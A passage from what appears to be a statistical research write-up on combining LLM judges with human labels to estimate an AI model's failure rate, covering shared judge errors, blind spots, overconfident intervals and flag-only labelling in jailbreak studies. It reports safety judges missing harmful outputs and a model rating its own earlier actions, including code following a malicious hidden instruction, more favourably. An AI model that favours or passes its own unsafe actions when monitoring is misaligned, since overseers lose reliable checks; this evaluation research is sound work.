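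Shared errors can more easily make the estimate worse when the judges are weak. For example, nine judges as weak as B, each with a ρ² of 0.044, together explain 29% of the variation if they err independently given the truth. With 50 labels, the variance of the corrected estimate is then 87% of the label-only variance. If r is 0.3, the judges explain only 12% of the variation, and the variance of the estimate rises to 109% of the label-only variance. The panel then makes the estimate worse than using no judges, even though each judge's ρ² is unchanged.

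Averaging the nine verdicts and estimating a single weight brings the variance back down to 90%. With 300 labels, estimating nine separate weights would give 91%. The protection therefore holds in this case, but only if the evaluator estimates fewer weights or has enough labels. These figures assume Gaussian distributions, and rare failures would make all of them worse.

### How a shared error can help

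Suppose 20% of safe outputs and 20% of unsafe outputs contain alarming words such as "poison". Judge 1 gives an output one point if it is unsafe and another if it contains alarming words, so its score is the truth plus a bias. Judge 2 gives a point only for alarming words, so its score is the same bias alone.

Used alone, judge 2 has a best weight of zero because its scores don't correlate with the human labels. Judge 1 alone explains 23% of the variation in the labels. But judge 1's score minus judge 2's score equals the true label on every output, so with both judges the best weights are 1 and −1, and the pair explains 100%. Averaging the two scores would explain only 7%. With the best weights, the corrected estimate is as precise as if people had labelled all 10,000 outputs.

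The effect is weaker but still present when verdicts are yes-or-no. If judge 1 flags any output that is unsafe or contains alarming words, it explains 17% alone and 80% when combined with judge 2, using weights of 1 and −0.95. The two judges cannot explain the remaining 20% because both flag every output that contains alarming words, so their verdicts don't separate the safe ones from the unsafe ones.

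Under a majority vote, by contrast, a panel of judge 1 and two judges of the second kind flags exactly the outputs that contain alarming words. The estimated failure rate is then 20% when the true rate is 5%, and the panel's verdict is unrelated to whether an output is safe.

Human labels matter here because they show which part of judge 1's score tracks the truth. An evaluator who suspects a particular bias could deliberately add a measure that is easy to compute and captures only that bias, such as answer length or a count of certain words.

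In an ordinary panel, the benefit is probably small. Suppose B flags every safe output that A wrongly flags and catches no unsafe output that A misses. Any output that A flags and B clears must then be unsafe, so B's best weight is slightly negative, at −0.04. But the pair explains only 44.7% of the variation, compared with 44.1% for A alone and 45.5% for the pair if their errors were independent. B adds nothing when the correlation between their verdicts is about 0.32, which is between the independent case and this one.

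Subtraction also explains some of the weights in the experiments by Cowen-Breen and colleagues. When the budget was large, their method gave cheaper judges the opposite sign from more expensive ones on outputs that both had marked. It used the cheap judge to help estimate the expensive judge's flag rate in the pool, rather than to remove a bias. In both cases, subtraction works because the difference between two similar judges varies less than either judge alone.

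Some forms of regularisation would remove this benefit. Limiting every weight to between 0 and 1 rules out subtraction. Screening judges one at a time would drop judge 2, which has no correlation with the labels. Ridge keeps judge 2 but weakens the subtraction. A ridge penalty strong enough to halve judge A's weight reduces the gain from A by a quarter and the gain from the perfect pair of scoring judges by just over half.

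### Sparse weights or equal weights?

Shared errors can make the best weights sparse, with many zeros, or dense, with none. Which one happens depends on why the judges agree.

Imagine a small model trained to imitate judge A, which copies A's verdict except for occasional random slips. Everything the imitator detects about the truth comes through A, so once A is in the panel, the imitator's best weight is exactly zero. More generally, the second of two judges gets a zero weight when

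its correlation with the labels = the first judge's correlation with the labels × the correlation between the two judges

Chen, Wang and colleagues expect sparse weights because of this kind of redundancy. The lasso handles it well because, apart from sampling noise, the lasso leaves out the imitator at any penalty strength as long as it keeps A.

If equally good judges instead detect the same signs of danger but each makes its own random mistakes, the best weights are equal and nonzero. For nine judges like A with r = 0.6, each weight is about 0.10, compared with 0.573 when A is used alone.

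Having nine nonzero weights instead of two strains the sparsity condition behind the no-harm guarantee. The evaluator would need around 6,000 labels instead of 300 to meet the condition as comfortably. The "weakly sparse" version of the condition does not help, because all nine weights are the same size and add up to 0.89.

Li and colleagues give some evidence that the dense pattern is more common than one in which most judges imitate a few originals. When they averaged their 32 judges, between 34% and 44% of a typical judge's error variance remained, measured against the spread of human labels. If the judges' errors had been uncorrelated, about 3% would have remained. The judges therefore shared a large error, but more than half of the variance was specific to individual judges and cancelled in the average. Balasubramanian and colleagues argue on general grounds that dependence among language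 models is dense, unlike dependence among human annotators, who may fall into distinct groups such as employees of one firm.

Li reports that a lasso-type penalty did not produce sparse weights at any strength tried, with panels of 38 to 174 judges. This only weakly supports the dense pattern, because a strong enough penalty removes every judge by construction.

A panel can look diverse and still add little accuracy. Li and colleagues compare two panels of four judges whose individual errors are equally large. The first has two pairs of identical judges, with no correlation between the pairs. In the second, every pair of judges has an error correlation of 0.5. The second panel scores 14% higher on a standard measure of diversity, but its average verdict has 25% more squared error. This is because the diversity measure squares the correlations, which gives two perfect correlations more weight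 than six moderate ones, whereas the error of an average depends on their plain sum. The first panel is as accurate as two independent judges, and the second is equivalent to only 1.6. The first also suits the lasso, which can drop one judge from each pair without losing accuracy, while the second needs equal weights.

The lasso can still work reasonably well when the sparsity condition is broken, especially if the judges largely duplicate one another. Suppose it keeps three of nine equally good judges when the best solution would use all nine. If the judges err independently, the explained share falls from 88% to 70%. It falls from 68% to 60% when r is 0.6, and from 48% to 47% when r is 0.9.

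Averaging the judges, which ridge approximates, still does better than fitting separate weights when labels are few. With an r of 0.6 and 50 labels, averaging reduces the variance to 32% of the label-only variance, compared with 39% for separate weights on all nine judges and 43% for separate weights on three of them.

### Unstable weights, stable estimate

Near-duplicate judges make individual weights very hard to estimate. If two judges are each as good as A and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.99, the best weight for each is 0.29. With 300 labels, each estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.26, so one judge could easily get 0.55 and the other 0.03, and another sample could reverse them. But the sum of the two weights, 0.58, has a standard error of only 0.04.

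The sum is stable because it depends on how the judges' shared verdicts relate to the human labels, and the sample contains plenty of evidence about that. How the sum is split between the judges depends only on outputs where they disagree. At a correlation of 0.99, the whole pool has about 13 such outputs, and most samples of 300 contain none.

The split of weight between two nearly identical judges matters little to the estimated failure rate. Suppose they disagree on exactly one output in the sample, which the first judge flags, the second clears and people mark unsafe. An ordinary regression fits that output perfectly by giving the first judge a weight of about 0.99 and the second about −0.42. These weights look absurd for such similar judges, but the judges' flag rates in the sample differ by only one output in 300. The estimated failure rate is therefore only 0.23 percentage points lower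 than with equal weights, about a quarter of its standard error.

The Gaussian loss factor contains no correlation because, as two judges become more alike, the error in how weight is split between them grows, but the difference between their scores, which that error multiplies, shrinks at the same rate. Adding a near-duplicate to a panel increases the variance by about as much as adding a judge that tosses a coin, which is 0.3% with 300 labels.

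The calculation breaks down if the judges never disagree in the labelled sample, because the table of variances then has no unique solution for the weights. Chen, Wang and colleagues handle this by adding a small constant to the table's diagonal, which amounts to a slight ridge penalty and splits the weight evenly between identical judges.

The weights of correlated judges are therefore a poor guide to their quality. An excellent judge may get a weight near zero because a nearly identical judge received all the weight, and a negative weight may arise by chance from one or two outputs.

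Unstable weights can do more harm when they decide individual verdicts. Kohli tried weights based on the inverse of the judges' error correlation matrix, fitted to the correct answers and tested with cross-validation. On RewardBench, the weighted vote closed 20.6% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, more than any other method, but on AlphaNLI it was less accurate than a simple majority vote. Kohli left it out of the main comparison because it was unstable. The test involved no correction against human labels, so it shows that correlation-based weights are fragile but not how they would affect a corrected failure rate.

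### A guarantee that runs out for near-duplicates

Cowen-Breen and colleagues prove a limit on how much an inaccurate covariance table can harm MultiPPI:

mean squared error ≤ best possible error + 4 × label-only variance × (error in the table / smallest eigenvalue)

The table here includes the human labels as well as the judges' verdicts. The bound applies only if the error in the table is at most half the table's *smallest eigenvalue*. The error in the table is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in its entries. The smallest eigenvalue is the lowest variance that any weighted combination of the labels and verdicts can have when its squared weights add up to 1.

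When two judges are near-duplicates, the combination of their verdicts with the lowest variance is the difference, which is almost always zero. For two judges like A with a correlation of 0.95, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.0032, compared with 0.018 for A alone. Dividing by such a small number makes the limit on the harm very loose.

In practice, the bound would not apply. With 300 labels, the typical error in the table for the two near-duplicates is about 0.034, more than 20 times the permitted maximum. Meeting the condition would take over 100,000 labels, more than the pool contains. Even for judge A alone, the evaluator would need about 1,800 labels.

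Near-duplicate judges do not necessarily ruin the estimate. The bound is loose for them because it has to cover the worst error that a table of a given accuracy could contain, including one that makes the small difference between two judges look like a strong signal. Ordinary sampling error is less harmful, since it usually affects near-identical judges in near-identical ways. The bound also becomes looser when a judge is excellent. If a judge disagreed with people on only one output in 1,000, the difference between its verdicts and the human labels would hardly vary, and the smallest eigenvalue would be about 0.0005. A small eigenvalue therefore shows that two columns of the table are nearly the same, but they may be two judges or a judge and the human labels.

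The bound has a version for Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, but it still divides by the smallest eigenvalue of the true table. Both versions treat the estimated table as independent of the data used for the final estimate, whereas the experiments used the same labels to estimate the table and to compute the final estimate.

Shrinkage does help with the weights. If the Ledoit–Wolf mixing share is 0.1, the two near-duplicate judges keep 95% of the weight on what they have in common but only a third of the weight on their difference. Alternatively, averaging the two into one judge before fitting brings the smallest eigenvalue back to about 0.018.

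### What the experiments have tested

The simulation that showed SPI+'s advantage did not include shared errors. Chen, Wang and colleagues generated each judge's verdicts from the true label using only that judge's sensitivity and specificity, which implies that the judges' errors are independent given the true label.

The simulated verdicts were still correlated. With 20% positive labels, the best two judges' verdicts had a correlation of about 0.57, entirely because both judges tracked the true labels. The experiment therefore tested whether a penalty can control a large number of weights when judges agree because they are accurate, but not whether it still works when they agree because they make the same errors.

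Shared errors could increase or reduce SPI+'s advantage over the unpenalised method. Weaker judges that repeat the mistakes of better ones add less information, so the unpenalised method would probably start to lose precision at a smaller panel size, and SPI+ would lose less by dropping judges. But if the best weighting used many of the judges, or depended on subtracting one judge's output from another's, a lasso would remove some useful judges.

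Other simulations have the same limit. Shan and colleagues added independent noise to each of their two simulated predictors. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which studies statistical tests with imperfect judges, includes a ridge version of PPI and chooses the penalty by cross-validation. It generates synthetic verdicts by flipping each true label at random, with separate probabilities for unsafe and safe outputs.

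The experiments on MultiPPI come closest to a test with shared errors. In one, the four judges of mathematical solutions shared one chain of reasoning, so each had read everything the previous one had written. In another, which checked facts in biographies of 524 computer scientists, the judges were debates of one or two rounds among one to three copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Judges built from one model are very likely to share errors, yet in both experiments, MultiPPI with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage produced estimates with lower error than the simpler methods did at every budget. In the biography test, its 95% intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time at the largest budgets.

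These results are encouraging, but they do not isolate the effect of shared errors, because Cowen-Breen and colleagues did not vary how strongly the judges' errors correlated or compare the panels with independent judges. They also used shrinkage rather than a lasso, and neither task was about safety. In the biography test, the reference labels came from a majority vote of five verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than from people, so any mistake that both Gemini models made would have counted as correct.

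A brief search found no later test of SPI+, or of any other lasso-based correction, on judges known to share errors. Such a test could use existing data, because Li and colleagues have published their judges' individual votes, including those on toxic comments. A researcher could repeatedly draw 50 to 300 labelled comments, estimate the share of toxic comments with each kind of penalty, and compare the errors in those estimates with the errors from simulated judges that are equally accurate but make mistakes independently.

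## What happens when judges miss the failures the tested model is prone to?

A judge can go wrong on the same outputs as the model it is testing. If a model gives bad investment advice because it has learned a common mistake about investing, a judge that has learned the same mistake will pass the advice as safe. Only the human labels can reveal the failure. The corrected estimate of the failure rate is still right on average, but if such failures are rare, most labelled samples contain none of them. When that happens, the estimate is too low and its interval is too narrow.

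### Why a judge and a tested model fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often models make the same mistake. It covers 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and 20 models that rated 1,800 résumé-job pairs. When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

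Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also did, even when their developers and architectures differed.

The paper then used some of the models as judges and treated each judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer, because a wrong answer counted as correct when the judge had given the same one. Each judge also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it got wrong itself. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove an extreme case for questions with two possible answers. If every tested model is right wherever the judge is right, the judge ranks the models in exactly the reverse order, because a better model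 disagrees with the judge more often.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same favouritism when judges marked written answers. Nine judges marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 hard questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The researchers also used a multiple-choice version of the questions to measure how similar each model was to each judge, meaning how far their agreement exceeded what their accuracy alone would produce. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation arose because accurate models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after allowing for accuracy. In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B gave the smaller Qwen2.5-7B a higher score than Llama-3.1-70B (71% against 67%), although the small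 Qwen model did worse on the multiple-choice version (41% right against 51%).

A newer judge may still miss the failures the tested model is prone to. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models' answers to exam-style questions and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes, even among models from different developers. This is a correlation, so it does not show what causes the similarity. Overlapping training data is a plausible cause, and other studies suggest three more.

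A judge may be unable to recognise a mistake that it would make itself. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), an expensive judge praised a bug in a programming task about time intervals. The same bug appeared in the judge's own solutions, and it solved the task in only one of three attempts. A cheaper judge solved the task in all three attempts and was not misled by the bug. The test was tiny, but *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) similarly reports that models judged answers less accurately on requests where they could not improve their own answers.

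Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four model families compare answers to general chat prompts. An answer received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in its own family than from the other three, even though no judge saw its own answers. Controlling for human quality labels did not reduce the effect, but controlling for how predictable each judge found the text reduced it by 61%. This suggests that judges favour text resembling what they would write, though the analysis cannot prove it.

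The judges in a panel usually receive the same material, so they may all lack the document that would reveal an error. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges on whether claims matched a source text. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of errors caught and the share of correct claims passed, so guessing scores 50%. The best judge scored 58.7% without the source and the worst scored 77.5% with it, so using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing text.

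### Evidence from safety judgements

Studies of safety judgements support parts of this picture, most clearly for models that check their own actions. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of code and computer actions. Models rated an action more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when the same action appeared in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious hidden instruction. Simply telling the model that it had written the code had little effect. An evaluator who gives the judge each output in a new conversation should therefore avoid most of this bias.

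Starting a new conversation does not remove all of a judge's preference for familiar answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer made little difference, so hiding the names would not help much. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount, but that figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answers.

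*MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests chatbots acting as mental-health counsellors, found no sign of favouritism. The two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, agreed on whether a reply was harmful 60% of the time when the counsellor was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 62% when it was Gemini 2.5. But this is weak evidence against shared blind spots, because two judges that both miss a harmful reply count as agreeing.

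The same problem affects a result from *ShallowDefend* (2026), which trains models to resist attacks spread over several messages. The trained model records its own safety decisions, which agreed with outside judges about as well as the judges agreed with one another. The model and the judges therefore seem to apply similar standards, but the comparison does not show whether the verdicts they share are correct.

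*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. Rewriting the judges' instructions may not be enough to fix this. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing standard of what is safe.

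These studies make it plausible that every judge in the panel misses some of the same failures, but they do not give what an evaluator would most like to know, which is what share of the model's failures these are.

### How much can a fallible judge save?

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on the number of human labels that a judge can save. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- The human labels and the judge's verdicts are both yes-or-no.
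- The evaluator labels a random sample of outputs.
- The estimate is unbiased.
- The judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is safe.

Under these assumptions, the squared correlation between verdicts and labels is at most 0.5. The judge can therefore at most halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision, however many outputs it marks.

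The last assumption means the judge makes at least as many errors as the tested model has failures. If the failure rate is 5%, a judge that is wrong on 5% or more of the outputs can help no more than doubling the number of labels would. As the tested model becomes safer, judges need to be more accurate to exceed this limit. At a failure rate of 0.3%, it applies to any judge that is wrong on 0.3% or more of the outputs.

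A short argument shows where the factor of two comes from.

1. Take all outputs that received the same verdict, and let q be the share that are unsafe. The variance of their true labels is q × (1 − q), which is at least half the smaller of q and 1 − q.
2. The smaller of q and 1 − q is the error rate of the best single guess for those outputs. Averaged over both verdicts, the variance that the judge leaves unexplained is therefore at least half the error rate of the best rule based on its verdicts.
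3. If the judge makes at least as many errors as there are failures, the best rule is to ignore it and call everything safe. The error rate of that rule is the failure rate, θ.
4. The judge therefore leaves a variance of at least θ/2. The labels' total variance is θ × (1 − θ), which is less than θ, so at least half of it remains unexplained.

Judge A from the running example is wrong on 3.85% of outputs when 5% are unsafe, so it is accurate enough that the limit of two doesn't apply. Under a more general version of the theorem, the limit is 2/ε for a judge that makes ε times as many errors as the model has failures. For judge A, that limit is about 2.6, but its actual gain is only 1.75.

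In practice, the gain was often well below two. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain for models available in 2024 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain exceeded two only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, the gain was below two for all six tested models with GPT-4 as the judge. The gain increased when judges could give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, but on MMLU it stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

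The theorem matters less when judging is much easier than the task, because the judge can then be more accurate than the model. It also does not cover evaluators who choose which outputs to label instead of sampling them at random.

### Does a panel escape the limit?

Combining several judges does not by itself avoid the limit. Dorner and colleagues extend their result to scores of any kind, so it also applies to a panel whose verdicts are combined into one probability. The argument above also works if each pattern of verdicts from the panel replaces the single verdict. The gain can exceed two only if the combined score predicts the human labels well enough that the last assumption no longer holds.

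Some panels could manage this. The nine correlated judges in the earlier example, each as good as A, give a gain of about 2.7, but that figure assumes each judge catches some failures the others miss. The panel Kohli tested did not meaningfully beat its best member, so a panel will probably rarely manage this if its best judge cannot.

A blind spot sets a separate limit, which more judges cannot change. Imagine a panel that catches every failure outside its blind spot and never flags a safe output. If failures are rare, the largest possible gain is about

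1 / (share of failures in the blind spot)

Even this otherwise perfect panel can multiply the labels by at most 10 if the blind spot contains a tenth of the failures, and by at most 1.5 if it contains two-thirds of them.

### When the missed failures are rare

In another example, a safer model has a failure rate of 0.3%, so a pool of 10,000 outputs contains 30 unsafe ones. Every judge in the panel flags the same ten of these and clears the other 20, and no judge flags a safe output. The raw rate is therefore 0.1%, a third of the true rate. Each judge still agrees with the human labels on 99.8% of outputs, though a judge that flagged nothing would agree on 99.7%. The theorem would allow a gain of three, but the gain is limited to 1.5 because every judge misses the same 20 unsafe outputs.

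The evaluator has 300 random outputs labelled and computes a corrected estimate. The best weight on the panel's shared verdict is 0.998, so a weight of 1 is nearly ideal. The estimate is then the panel's rate in the pool plus the share of labelled outputs that are missed failures:

corrected estimate = 0.1% + (missed failures in the sample / 300)

Each labelled output has a 0.2% chance of being a failure that the judges missed, so a sample of 300 has about a 55% chance (0.998³⁰⁰) of containing none. If it contains one, the estimate rises by 0.33 percentage points.

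| Missed failures in the sample | Share of samples | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 33% | 0.43% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.77% |
| 3 or more | 2% | 1.10% or more |

Across all samples, the estimates average 0.3%, which is the true rate, but more than half of them are only a third of that and the rest are too high. When the estimate is too low, the correction has changed nothing, and the evaluator reports the same number as someone who used the judges without any human labels.

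The judges still help by the usual measure, the standard error. They lower it from 0.32 points with human labels alone to 0.26, as much as raising the number of labels from 300 to 450 would. But the standard error describes how much estimates vary over many repeated tests, and an evaluator usually runs the test only once.

Estimating the weight from the same sample makes the problem worse. About 74% of samples contain no output that the panel flagged. The panel's verdicts in such a sample are all the same, so they provide no evidence about how much weight to give it. If the software sets the weight to zero, the estimate uses only the human labels. In 41% of all samples, there are no flagged outputs and no human-labeled failures, so the estimate is then zero even though the judges have found ten unsafe outputs in the pool.

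### Why regularisation cannot find the missing failures

Regularisation changes only the weights on the verdicts, and no weights can separate a missed failure from a safe output with the same verdicts.

The formula for the corrected estimate makes this concrete. In a sample with no missed failures, the human failure rate equals the panel's flag rate, f, so with weight w

corrected estimate = (1 − w) × f + w × 0.1%

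Over all such samples, f averages 0.1%, so the estimate averages 0.1% whatever the weight. A smaller weight only makes the estimate vary more from sample to sample. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate is 0.05% if the sample contains no flagged output and 0.22% if it contains one. With a weight of 1, it is 0.1% in both cases.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses information theory to state the general principle that rescoring or aggregating a test's results cannot make them stronger evidence about the model's safety.

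Adding a judge that catches some of the missed failures may not help, because a sample can show that the judge is useful only if the sample contains a failure that the rest of the panel missed. In 55% of samples, the human labels match the original panel's verdicts exactly, so the regression gives the new judge a weight of zero, with or without a penalty. If the new judge also flags a few safe outputs, it looks like a source of false alarms.

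### Why the interval is too narrow

The usual interval is also misleading when the sample contains no missed failures. At a weight of 1, the standard formula for the variance of the estimate is

variance of the verdicts / N + variance of (human label − verdict) / n

The second part measures how much the judges' errors vary in the labelled sample, so it is zero if the sample contains no judge errors. With 10,000 verdicts, the first part alone gives a standard error of 0.03 percentage points. The reported 95% interval then runs from 0.04% to 0.16%, well below the true rate of 0.3%.

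Because this happens in 55% of samples, the 95% interval contains the true failure rate only about 45% of the time. The label-only interval fails in the same way, but less often. It has zero width when the sample contains no failures, which happens in 41% of samples, so it contains the true rate about 59% of the time. Although the judges make the estimate more precise on average, they make its usual interval less reliable.

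Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) saw a milder version of this in *Pro-Active Inference* when they estimated the fraud rate among 142,404 real card transactions, 223 of which were fraudulent. The starting model put the probability of fraud below 1% for 39 of those 223. A random sample of about 3,560 labeled transactions (2.5% of the total) contained between five and six frauds on average. With random sampling, the 95% intervals from PPI contained the true rate 92.1% of the time, compared with between 63% and 82% for methods that used the model's predictions to choose which transactions to label.

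Wu and colleagues suspect that the confident mistakes were part of the cause. A sample that misses them can understate both the fraud rate and the standard error. Their random samples were almost 12 times as large as the sample of 300 here, which helps explain why PPI's coverage fell much less.

Resampling doesn't solve the problem. A *bootstrap* interval comes from drawing many new samples from the labelled outputs and measuring how much the estimate varies. If the labelled outputs include no missed failures, the new samples can't include any either. Arawjo found bootstrap intervals overconfident in nearly every small-sample simulation and advises against using them with fewer than 100 outputs.

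### What a sample with no missed failures can show

An honest interval has to allow for failures that the sample was too small to catch. If the true rate of missed failures is r, a random sample of 300 contains none with probability (1 − r)³⁰⁰. The upper limit is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − r)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives r = 0.99%

For n labels, the bound is close to 3/n, so statisticians call it the *rule of three*. Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A sample of 300 with no missed failures is therefore consistent with a missed-failure rate of up to about 1%, five times the true rate in the example. Adding the 0.1% that the judges flagged gives an upper limit of about 1.1% for the total failure rate, compared with 0.16% from the usual interval.

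The limit is still valid when the sample contains missed failures, as long as the evaluator uses the exact calculation instead of the rule of three. One missed failure in 300 raises the upper limit for missed failures to about 1.6%.

*SignalCount* (2026), a system that estimates how many records in a large collection match a description, uses the same idea. When a sample contains no matching records, the ordinary interval would run from zero to zero, which "would claim a certainty the sample cannot support". The system instead sets the upper limit at 2.303/n, based on a 10% probability rather than 5%, or at 1%, whichever is higher.

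The rule assumes that the labels are correct and that the evaluator drew the sample at random from the outputs of interest. The number of labels needed grows quickly as the failure rate to be ruled out gets smaller. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates that 29 trials without a failure put the rate below 10%, 299 put it below 1%, and 2,995 put it below 0.1%. The evaluator would need about 1,500 labels to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the missed failures in the example.

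Finding no missed failures in 300 labels is weak evidence of how big the blind spot is. Kaur measures such evidence by comparing how likely the result is under two possible failure rates. A sample of 300 contains no missed failures 55% of the time if their rate is 0.2%, and 74% of the time if it is 0.1%. An evaluator who first thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 43% chance.

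## When can the human labels no longer correct the judges?

The corrected estimate takes its average from the human labels, so it goes wrong when those labels are unrepresentative or inaccurate. This can happen when evaluators label only outputs that a judge has flagged, reuse labels from another model, or rely on labellers who make mistakes. Adding judges or penalising their weights doesn't help, because both change only how much the judges' verdicts affect the estimate.

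### Labelling only what a judge flags

Most outputs in a safety test are harmless refusals, so researchers often save money by labelling only the outputs that a judge has flagged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), a large study of this kind, measures how well judges assess answers to harmful requests, including requests altered to get past a model's safety training. It used 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, with four open-weight models and five test methods. A first judge, StrongREJECT, scored every answer. People then rated only the answers it flagged as harmful, on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

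The research team labelled 2,370 answers and hired labellers did another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. The paper gives the total as 6,442 in one place, apparently by mistake. People marked 1,437 answers harmful (22%) and 5,205 harmless (78%). The paper swaps these two percentages, but the counts fit its report that ratings became rarer from 1 to 5.

About 78% of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were therefore false alarms. The labels cannot show how many harmful answers it missed, because nobody looked at the answers it cleared.

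The same design would fail with judge A from the running example. If people labelled all 685 outputs that A flags, they would find 400 unsafe ones and report a failure rate of 4%. The true rate is 5%, and more labels could not close the gap because the other 100 failures are among the cleared outputs. In general, with *precision* as the share of flags that are correct,

raw rate × precision = failure rate × sensitivity

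Schwinn and colleagues use this product to remove false alarms from reported rates. In one comparison, the test method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the correction. That method can collect up to 10,000 answers per request, and the usual practice is to count a success if the judge flags any of them. Even a judge with 97% specificity has a 95% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 100 safe answers, if its errors are independent.

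The product does not correct for missed failures. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used data in which missed failures can be counted, because people had labelled cleared answers as well as flagged ones. The 596 answers came from the set that HarmBench's developers used to validate their classifier, and three people had labelled each answer. Gao compared that classifier with three small chat models given a short grading prompt. The published figures imply that 270 of the answers, or 45%, were harmful.

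| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Raw rate | Raw rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 87% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 99% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 99% | 3% | 3% |

Multiplying a judge's estimate by its precision works well for the classifier, which misses almost nothing. It barely changes the two Qwen models' estimates, which are far too low. An evaluator who labelled only flagged answers would have found that Qwen2.5-7B had 94% precision and might have thought it an excellent judge. Gao did not tune the prompts, so better instructions might have raised the Qwen models' sensitivity, and stronger models might do better too.

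The ordinary corrected estimate fails more visibly on a sample made up of flagged outputs. Judge A flags 100% of that sample, compared with 6.85% of the pool. With a weight of 1, the estimated failure rate would be −35%. The evaluator cannot use these labels to choose a better weight either, because Judge A's verdict is the same on every labelled output.

The filter also affects the finding that gave *A Coin Flip for Safety* its title. Schwinn and colleagues tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50%. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption. StrongREJECT had already misclassified all the harmless answers in this test as harmful, and the filter had removed most ordinary refusals, which are easy to classify. The result shows that judges do badly on hard cases, but it does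 not measure their accuracy across a whole pool.

The test provides further evidence that the judges share errors. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on answers that the other three judges all got wrong.

### Labelling where the judges are likely to be wrong

Evaluators can use the verdicts to choose which outputs to label without making the estimate biased. SPI++, the third method in the paper that introduced SPI+, does this in several rounds:

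1. Label a small random sample, called the pilot.
2. Fit the penalised weights, as in SPI+.
3. Use the labels so far to predict how large an error the weighted verdicts will leave on each unlabelled output.
4. Give each output a chance of selection proportional to the predicted error, up to a maximum of 100%.
5. Label the outputs selected, then repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

The final estimate weights each human label by one divided by its output's chance of being selected for labeling. An output with a 10% chance counts as ten outputs if it is selected and as none if it is not, so on average it counts once. This works only if every output has a known chance above zero. The filter in *A Coin Flip for Safety* gave the answers it cleared no chance of selection, so no weighting can correct for their absence.

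An output can enter the sample in the pilot or in any later round, so

overall chance = 1 − (1 − pilot chance) × (1 − round 1 chance) × (1 − round 2 chance) × …

Chen, Wang and colleagues' formula for this chance appears to have a misplaced bracket. As printed, it gives chances that do not add up to the labelling budget, and an evaluator who used them would get a biased estimate.

The simulations used about 150 labels, 30% of them for the pilot and the rest for four further rounds. When 10% of the true labels were positive, SPI++ found 42% to 44% more positives than random sampling, and its error was substantially lower than SPI+'s. When 20% were positive, it found 14% to 21% more, and its error was only slightly lower. Results got worse when the pilot used more than half the labels, because too few were left for targeted selection.

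These simulations did not include blind spots, where every judge misses the same failures. The simulated judges erred independently, so most failures were flagged by at least one of them. If the pilot contains no failures from a blind spot, the method predicts almost no error on outputs that every judge clears, and the later rounds select few of those outputs for human labeling.

For example, suppose that a pool has 10,000 outputs. At least one judge flags 1,000 of them, and 500 of those are unsafe. Every judge clears the other 9,000, of which 20 are unsafe, so the true failure rate is 5.2%. A pilot that labels 50 outputs at random gives each output a 0.5% chance of selection, and has a 90% chance of including none of the 20 unsafe outputs that the judges missed. If later rounds then avoid the cleared outputs, each one's overall chance of being labeled stays close to 0.5%. A single missed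 failure in the sample would therefore count as 200 outputs and add 2 percentage points to the estimate.

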